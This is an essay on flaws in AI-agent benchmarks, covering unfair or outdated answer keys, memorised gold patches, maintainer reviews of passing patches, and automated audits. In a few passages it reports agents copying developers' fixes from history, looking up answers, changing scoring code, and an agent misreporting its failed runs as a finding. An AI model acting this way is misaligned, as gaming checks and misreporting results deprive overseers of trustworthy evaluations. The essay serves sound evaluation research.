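The first two patches passed both the crash check and the maintainers' tests. They are good patches, but they are little evidence of whether the agent could have fixed the bugs unaided. Le and colleagues don't treat the history search as misconduct, because a developer would reasonably do the same. Their standard harness now deletes the project's history, blocks the web tools and keeps the reference patch where the agent can't read it.

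### When the stronger suite asks for more than the task

An auditor who works from the gold patch can turn its accidental details into requirements. A correct patch that solves the problem another way then fails, even though the audit was meant to find wrong patches that pass.

The Django example is open to this objection. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and the conversion comes from the gold patch. The 25 patches are less robust, but they fail the task only if Django is supposed to accept a number as a password.

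To avoid overly strict tests, Yu and colleagues loosened the tests automatically and then inspected all 500 tasks by hand. They found 53 where the new tests still enforced details of the gold patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The gold patch also shortened those values to 42 characters, and a new test required this, although the issue did not. The 19.8% figure comes from the corrected tests. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the main finding still holds. Yu and colleagues report that 10.6% of all tasks had overly strict tests, but only about half the tasks gained a test that rejected anything, so the rate among those that affect the result may be closer to a fifth.

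TestJack's reviewer agent judges each test by the task description and ignores the reference solution. When the description only implies a behaviour and most models that passed the task omitted it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and don't count the test against the patch. For example, one task asked for a flag showing whether a scrolling log is "following the end", without saying what it should report when automatic scrolling is off. In all 30 passing attempts, the flag behaved differently from the one in the reference solution, and none lost credit for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also excuse real faults, because many models may skip the same clear requirement.

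Their comparison of methods shows how much the result depends on such choices. On the same 2,931 passing attempts from three benchmarks, SWE-ABS tests refuted 8.5%, the full TestJack audit refuted 43.2%, and a cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses tests from a few attempts on all the others, refuted 63.6%. The full audit also refuted only about half of the attempts that either of the other methods refuted. Language models made the judgements in all three, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The 34.4% headline figure is therefore much less secure than the AtCoder result.

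Contest problems avoid most of this difficulty because each problem statement specifies exactly which inputs are allowed. Xie and colleagues had a language model write a checker for each problem from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would check. Using these checkers, the researchers kept 906 apparent failures and dropped 1,094 because every input that had broken those programs was illegal.

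Le and colleagues rely on the maintainers to know what the software should do. They excluded bugs whose fix came without a meaningful test, and confirmed that the real fix passes every check. The tests therefore accept one correct patch, but Le and colleagues acknowledge that some may be too narrow and reject other correct patches. They suggest reading the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. The harness also restores the original test files before it adds the maintainers' tests. In an earlier run, an agent had fixed a bug correctly but edited the same test file as the maintainers. The edits conflicted, so the harness could not install the new tests and recorded a failure.

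## Audits that find answer keys wrong, outdated or too strict

Auditors can also review programs that a benchmark rejected to see whether the rejections were fair. If a rejected program does what the task described, the fault is in the answer key, even if the reference solution passes.

A task about leap years could have any of these faults:

| Fault in the key | Example |
|---|---|
| Requires a name that the task never mentions | The tests import a helper function called `is_century` |
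| Tests several fixes when the task described one | The task reports an error for 2100, and the tests also cover years before the modern calendar |
| Contradicts the task | The task says to return `True`, and the tests expect the word "yes" |
| Depends on a software version | The tests compare an error message word for word, and a new version of Python rewords it |
| Records something that has since changed | The tests expect `next_leap_year()` to return 2024, which was right in 2023 |

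Answer keys that require names or fixes the task doesn't mention usually have that flaw when the benchmark is released, and the same is true of contradictions. Keys that depend on a software version or on changing facts start out correct and become outdated.

### The problems that a model kept failing

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

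OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too wide: the tests check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
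| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. If the other 362 problems had no such faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because o3 may have consistently solved some problems with unfair tests by remembering the original fix.

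If all 82 problems (16.4%) were impossible without outside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models were already at 80.9%, so even this share of problems would explain much of the slowdown.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asked for these diagrams to use Python's type hints, so that an argument written as `a: str = None` would appear as `a : String`. The developers put part of their fix into a new function, and their test file imports it by name:

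```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, but the test file imports it. If an agent puts the same logic inside an existing function, Python raises an import error before it runs any test in the file. The agent therefore fails even the tests of the diagrams, although its diagrams are correct.

The example of a wide test comes from the mathematics library sympy. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function omits x = 0, which is a solution whenever a is a multiple of p. For instance, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

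But the developers' pull request closed three issues and also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The benchmark took its description from one issue and its tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

A fuller description would make the sympy task fair. The pylint task is harder to repair that way, because the description would have to name a function that didn't exist when the user reported the problem. Rewriting its tests to check only the diagrams would be better.

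### When a pass is a sign of memory

A solver who has only the task description should almost never pass a test that requires a name the description doesn't give, so a pass on such a task needs an explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

One of them, from Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the name of this Django parameter, a guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django added it in version 4.1.

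Passing an unfair task can be strong evidence that a model remembers the fix. Suppose a model that remembers it passes 80% of the time, while one that doesn't has a 1% chance of guessing the right name. A pass is then 80 times as likely with memory as without it. On a fair task, a capable model might pass 80% of the time either way, so a pass would not be evidence of memory.

The 1% figure is the weak point because some names follow a project's conventions and are easier to guess than a reviewer might think. The 31 passes may therefore not all come from memory. The Django case is stronger evidence of memory than a pass alone because the reasoning refers to later versions of Django.

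OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and gold patch, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce details of them. It tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview this way. When the evidence of memorization looked strong, a separate model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

All three models reproduced at least some details exactly. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the task's description and the gold patch's new pattern for valid usernames. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so the probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

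Narrow tests worsen the effect of memorization because they reject a correct fix that a model works out itself but pass the original fix recalled from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation didn't last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit had three parts:

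1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the project's code. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

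OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit, so the closest figure for SWE-bench Verified is the minimum of 16.4%. The 30% may be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks and so did not count any faults the filter missed.

The 30% of tasks counted as broken includes false greens as well as false reds. OpenAI's categories are overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

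In the clearest contradiction, the agent had to write code that turns entries in a table of contents into Markdown, a simple text format. The prompt specified the output down to the individual space. With a dot standing for each space, its example and the hidden test differ by one character:

```text
Prompt:       ·|·Chapter·1·|·1
Hidden test:  ··|·Chapter·1·|·1
```

An agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail. OpenAI blames faults like this on how the tasks were made. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often after long discussions, and the tests in a pull request check one particular change. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

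When a key has errors in both directions, they can cancel out in the total, so a steady pass rate is poor evidence that the key is sound. In the *CodeAssay* (2026) benchmark, auditors found tests that required unstated behaviour in 28 tasks, reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests in 7, and weak tests in 59. They repaired the tasks and regraded 1,890 programs. Of these, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 points, although 9% of the individual results had changed.

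A reference solution that fails its own tests is easy to find by running it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded 2 of 542 short programming problems before its experiments because their reference solutions failed their own tests.

### Keys that websites break

Answer keys become outdated fastest when they depend on something other people control. OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024, tests whether agents can operate a computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet or finding a hire car online. Many of its web tasks use live sites. The checking code decides whether the agent has succeeded by looking for a particular element on the page, such as a box with a certain class name. If the site's owners change that name, the unchanged check can fail an agent that did the task correctly.

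Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the drop would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task, so the figure looks more like an upper limit. In slides on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu classifies the problem as "outdated reference solutions", though it is mostly the checking code that is outdated, because the tasks often still have a correct solution.

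XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported problems in the OSWorld benchmark, which its maintainers had already spent more than 400 hours checking before release. One task relied on a download button that speedtest.net had since removed. Booking tasks expired as their dates passed or venues became unavailable. Other checks had been too strict from the start. For a task that asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, the maintainers decided to accept the result whether or not the agent also changed the blank line between them.

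Such repairs make scores harder to compare over time. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if agents are no better. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a later version of OSWorld and found that the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the task instructions since the big update. Epoch AI also found that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, including a price calculation where the answer key had 24.93 but the reviewers got 25.27. About 10% of the tasks relied on live web data.

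If maintainers keep every old version, they can correct an answer key without making earlier results meaningless. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents a web research benchmark whose maintainers promise to manually recheck 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose answers came from websites, and to archive each version they replace.

If a benchmark's original maintainers stop updating it, others make their own repairs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes such repairs to WebVoyager, an older set of web tasks. One company dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Both companies could still report their results as WebVoyager scores, although they had changed the tasks.

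### How many recorded failures were wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such faults lead to a false red. They examined the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every attempt. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

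| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

Twenty-three of the failures (15.3%; 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were not the agent's fault. The causes varied by benchmark. AssistantBench uses questions about the open web, and its broken tasks involved search engines that no longer worked or pages that required visitors to prove they were human. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

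WorkArena checks records inside a business system instead of text on a public page. None of the 24 WorkArena failures examined was a wrong verdict, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrong verdicts among failures could still be as high as 12%. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their study doesn't measure how many recorded passes were wrong.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, avoids some of this trouble by hosting its own sites. It lists 31 of them, while the original had none. Agents then work on copies of the web, but a redesign of a live site can't change the result.

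### Facts that time has overtaken

Answers to questions about the world go out of date in the same way. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, lists China as the most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change and a search program to look up the current answers in July 2025. For those questions, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers no longer matched.

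Both ends of that range are uncertain because about 10% of the search results in a sample checked by people were wrong, and a wrong result can make a correct key look outdated. The 64%, for a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, also conflicts with other figures in the paper. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's changeable questions, and the key rejected that answer for 17.1% of them. That leaves 60.7% where the model's answer matched both the key and the current fact, so at most 39% of the key's answers can be outdated, unless the figures come from different set-ups.

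Most questions in these benchmarks have answers that don't change. A peer reviewer multiplied the share of questions whose answers can change by the share of those answers that were outdated, and found that outdated answers made up 0.8% to 8.8% of all answers, depending on the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, because models regularly lose marks for correct answers to the questions that can change.

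GPT-4o-mini lost marks for correct, current answers on 17% to 24% of the questions whose answers can change over time, which lowered its score on a whole benchmark by 0.4 to 4.5 points. The percentage matters more when testing whether a model's knowledge is current. The effect on the overall score is small, but a few points can decide the ranking of strong models.

### A checklist for benchmark makers

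Zhu and colleagues drew on cases like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. A website that blocks every agent violates task validity, and the pylint test violates outcome validity.

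Several checklist items would catch bad answer keys early. Benchmark makers should state the versions of the tools that a task needs, freeze the environment at release, have someone verify the answers, and supply a program that solves each task automatically. They should also investigate any easy task that every agent fails. Zhu and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

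The checklist also asks makers to estimate how far any remaining errors distort the scores. Zhu and colleagues work through an example with BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Let e be that share and p₀ the reported success rate. If a wrong key reverses every result, the true success rate is:

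p = p₀(1 − e) + (1 − p₀)e

This gives 69.1% for the leading system, which had a reported success rate of 74.9%. But the assumption is too strong, because an answer that fails against a wrong key can still be wrong. The formula counts all such answers as correct, which raises the weakest system's rate from 6.3% to 16.5%. A weak model is unlikely to have found so many correct queries that the reference solutions missed. Checking a sample of actual failures, as Dong and colleagues did, avoids this assumption.

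### Building the task and its key from one specification

Many of these faults arise because people write the parts of a task separately. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) divides a task into an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier, the program that checks the result. It uses the term "artifact drift" for cases where these parts describe slightly different tasks. The sympy problem fits this definition, since its instruction covers one issue and its tests cover three.

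Anchor generates all four parts from a single source:

1. An expert describes a business process, including the decisions, the rules and the goal. An engineer writes this as a set of mathematical constraints with adjustable values, such as prices, stock levels and deadlines.
2. The software chooses values and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for the best plan allowed by the constraints. The solver either rejects the values or finds a plan and proves that no better one exists.
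3. Four generators turn the solved problem into the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier.

Suppose two customers each order 10 units of a product, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers sell the product at the same price. The agent must buy 15 more units. If the stock level changes to 8, the database, solution and verifier change with it, and the agent must buy 12. The verifier accepts any plan that follows the rules at the lowest cost, so the agent may use either supplier. An answer key that accepted only the supplier in the reference solution would be too narrow, like the pylint test.

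Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business program. When they tested the verifiers, an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the solver's own solution received full marks on every task. They also looked for any agent that followed all the rules and beat the solver's supposedly best plan, which would have exposed an error in the constraints or the verifier. No agent did so in 16,159 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents matched the solver's plan in only 17.4% of attempts.

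These results show that the parts of each task agree. They don't show how much drift Anchor prevents, because Rana and Ivanov did not have people write the same tasks separately and count the disagreements. Agreement also doesn't make the key correct. If the expert forgets a rule, the solution and the verifier will both omit it, and the solution will still get full marks. For the same reason, a gold patch that copies Excel's error about 1900 passes a key that contains that error.

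Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this limit and add that a generator can express a correct rule badly. However, the method lets them correct a mistake once and regenerate every affected task. It suits work with explicit rules and a measurable goal, and would be hard to apply to benchmarks built from old pull requests.

### Automating the audit

For benchmarks that already exist, an agent can do much of the checking. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, present Auto Benchmark Audit, in which one agent collects a task's files and another inspects them. The inspecting agent records the evidence for each fault, suggests a repair, and puts the fault into one of three categories:

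- **Instruction:** the prompt leaves out something that the tests require. For example, it says to sort some records, but the tests accept only descending order.
- **Environment:** the machine lacks something that the task assumes. For example, the prompt says to inspect the project's history with git, but git is not installed.
- **Evaluation:** the tests reject correct work or accept wrong work, or the expected answer is wrong. For example, a test fails a program for leaving out a blank line at the end of its output.

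Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor faults, which an expert could work around, in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 14.1% for coding and over 40% for both medicine and safety, where grading often depends on a language model's judgement.

People then reviewed 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 leading benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault, rather than 25.7%, not counting any faults the agent missed.

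The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had proposed corrections that covered 21 separate faults, by Wang and colleagues' count. The agent found 14 of these faults and partly identified 3 more, which gives some idea of how many it misses. It also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without searching the web or the projects' history, though both pull requests may have been in its training data.

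The agent's verdicts depend on what it can read. In its basic mode it reads only the task's own files, while in a second mode it also reads records of other agents attempting the task. On average, the basic mode gave a major rating to 53% of the tasks that received one in the second mode. The records can reveal faults that appear only when the task runs, such as a missing program.

Agents' failures could lead the auditor to mistake a hard task for an unfair one. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, but removing hard, fair tasks would raise scores too. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and report that agents' failures did not drive the extra findings. A more direct test would be to remove the same number of equally hard tasks that the audit found sound, and compare the two increases.

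## Human review of patches that pass the tests

A developer who knows the calendar can read `year % 4 == 0` and notice that the century rule is missing, without thinking to test 1900. Reviewers can also judge things that behavioural tests don't measure, such as whether the code duplicates a function the project already has. In open-source projects, the maintainers review patches and decide whether to merge them into the project's main code, and they can reject a patch even if it works perfectly.

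A rejected patch is therefore a masked failure only if the reviewer found a real fault in the program's behavior. In the two review studies below, the agents never saw the tests used to grade their patches, so such a fault got past both these held-out tests and any tests the agent ran itself.

### Fifteen patches reviewed by hand

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares hidden tests with a reviewer's overall judgement. METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, took 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%).

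METR staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 patches had passed every test, but the reviewers considered none of them ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
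| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Only the first row clearly concerns masked failures. One in four is a very rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. The other problems were about as common whether or not the patch had passed, which suggests that the test results were a poor indicator of them.

One stdlib task called for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent's version passed all the tests, and the reviewer judged that it did the same job as the human-written version. But the reviewer objected that the agent had written its own counting code when the library already had a function for it, and had added needless type checks. METR estimated that fixing the whole patch would take 15 minutes.

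Another task was to write a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards and skipped empty slots, while the human version did neither. The tests didn't cover these differences, and the instructions didn't make clear which behavior was right, so the reviewer marked the core function as correct. An automatic comparison with the human solution could have wrongly marked it as a failure.

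The reviewers knew that an AI had written the patches, and the study had no control group of human patches to compare approval rates. When reviewers reject every patch, the cause may be bad patches, strict reviewers or both.

### Patches that had already been merged

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that addressed this. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Two of the maintainers were from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that METR used for a separate check.

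The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches but rated them, on average, as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about small fixes.

Reviewers also disagree in other fields. *BankerToolBench* tests AI on investment banking work. Two human reviewers of its results agreed 84.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

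Because of this disagreement, METR states each model's approval rate relative to the human rate:

adjusted rate = raw approval rate ÷ 0.68

A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches and 68% of the human patches, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. Test scores are not adjusted, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted approval rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR reports both differences, and together they imply the approximate averages in this table:

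| | Human patches | AI patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 100% | 58% |
| Approved by a maintainer | 68% | 23% |
| Approved, relative to the human rate | 100% | 33% |

Maintainers approved about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these patches.

The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average difference would be between about 15 and 29 points, so it is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

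Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approved 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the model's patches were good, rather than 50%. Other features of the study may have raised the human rate. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. Those patches were also finished versions, while each AI patch was a first attempt.

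### Faulty function or poor style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else, and "code quality" covered matters such as wordy code and ignored conventions. Only the first two describe masked failures, and only if the maintainer was right.

METR presents the split as a chart for each model, without percentages, and describes how it changed:

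- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches with faulty core functions among those that passed.
- With Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

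The share of passing patches that maintainers rejected therefore does not measure how often passing tests masked a failure. Much of the difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had little to do with whether their patches worked.

A maintainer's judgment that a patch doesn't work correctly is still an opinion until someone demonstrates the fault. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which could have made them too trusting. A failing test for each patch rejected as faulty, like the tests Qi and colleagues supplied, would distinguish real faults from misreadings.

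The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, to check whether the tests had wrongly rejected any. These patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them. METR takes this as a sign that the tests rarely reject valid patches, but the sample wasn't random, and a patch counted as valid only if the maintainer would merge it. A patch that fixed the issue but failed an unfair test would not have counted if it also had poor style. OpenAI's audits, which examined the tests themselves, found many more unfair tests.

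### First attempts and few reviewers

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Human developers normally revise their work after getting comments, but the agents had no chance to do so. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that the patches that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

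This objection is strongest for formatting and documentation, which an agent can usually fix once someone asks. It is weaker for masked failures, because an agent whose tests all pass has little reason to look for a fault until a reviewer has already done the hard part of finding it.

Four reviewers are also too few to separate a project's standards from one person's taste. The adjusted difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its large difference could reflect the project, the patches or that person. METR checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed repeated attempts at the same task, and found no sign of either.

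The study provides weaker evidence about progress over time. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the gap was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code.

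### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

Maintainers take a long time to read every patch, so some evaluators ask them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for changes to their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. Software checks some of the criteria, for example by running hidden tests, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

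A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it works. In one task, the agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. A blocker requires the function to be used for the whole message, so the patch fails. The objection is reasonable, but no test of the patch's current behaviour could reveal a fault.

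Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds larger tasks and more criteria for what it calls thoroughness. These criteria cover requirements that the agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A patch that fixes only the reported bug leaves a real one in the program, which is much closer to a masked failure than the `LOG_WARNING()` example is.

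This is in tension with OpenAI's audits, which treated tests of unstated behaviour as faulty. Both positions make sense, because some unstated requirements follow from the code and others exist only in the original developer's patch. The evaluator has to decide which kind each criterion is, and reasonable maintainers may disagree.

A merged patch isn't proof of correct code, because maintainers, like test suites, can miss faults. In 80% of the tasks in the new version, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. During one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project after human review.

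At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches. The score combines two things:

score = share of patches that meet every blocker × average rubric score of those patches

If the patches that met every blocker earned 90% of the available credit on average, a score of 49.1% would mean that about 55% of the patches were mergeable by these criteria. The other 45% would include working patches with poor design as well as faulty ones, so the score doesn't measure the rate of hidden test failures.

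The criteria also only predict what a maintainer would decide, since maintainers don't read each new patch. Outsiders can't easily check these predictions because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI reviewed the preceding version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and labeled it "Not enough info".

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI still grades some work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work and compared the results with the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

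*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores from an earlier round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The score is the percentage of listed requirements that a model's work met. Work that meets 65% of them still fails the task, because Epoch AI would reject or revise it if an employee had submitted it. The requirements also differ in difficulty, so a model can earn most of its credit on the easier ones.

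Both rounds are good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work below an employer's standard, but they don't measure how often masked failures occur. The earlier round's 11 tasks included graphic design and planning research, which often have no test suite. Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks in that round for a cluttered chart, and a model could have that weakness and still write sound code.

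Another result from the earlier round is closer to a masked failure. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed, but Hong and colleagues found the mistake by reading the report.

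## Records of agents at work in benchmarks, training and real projects

Hong and colleagues found GPT-6 Astra's mistake by reading its finished report. Evaluators can also read an agent's log, which records the commands it ran, the files it edited and often its written reasoning. Unlike a score, a log can show how a program came to pass or fail.

### What a log adds to a score

Two agents can submit the same working patch, one after tracing the bug and the other after copying the developers' fix. Both pass, and only their logs differ. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleading scores that evaluators discovered by reading logs. Some agents had looked up the answers or changed the scoring code, while others had failed because a tool was missing or the grader was faulty.

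Their own example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They used logs to find errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts, averaged across agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of the rise may come from removing hard tasks, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

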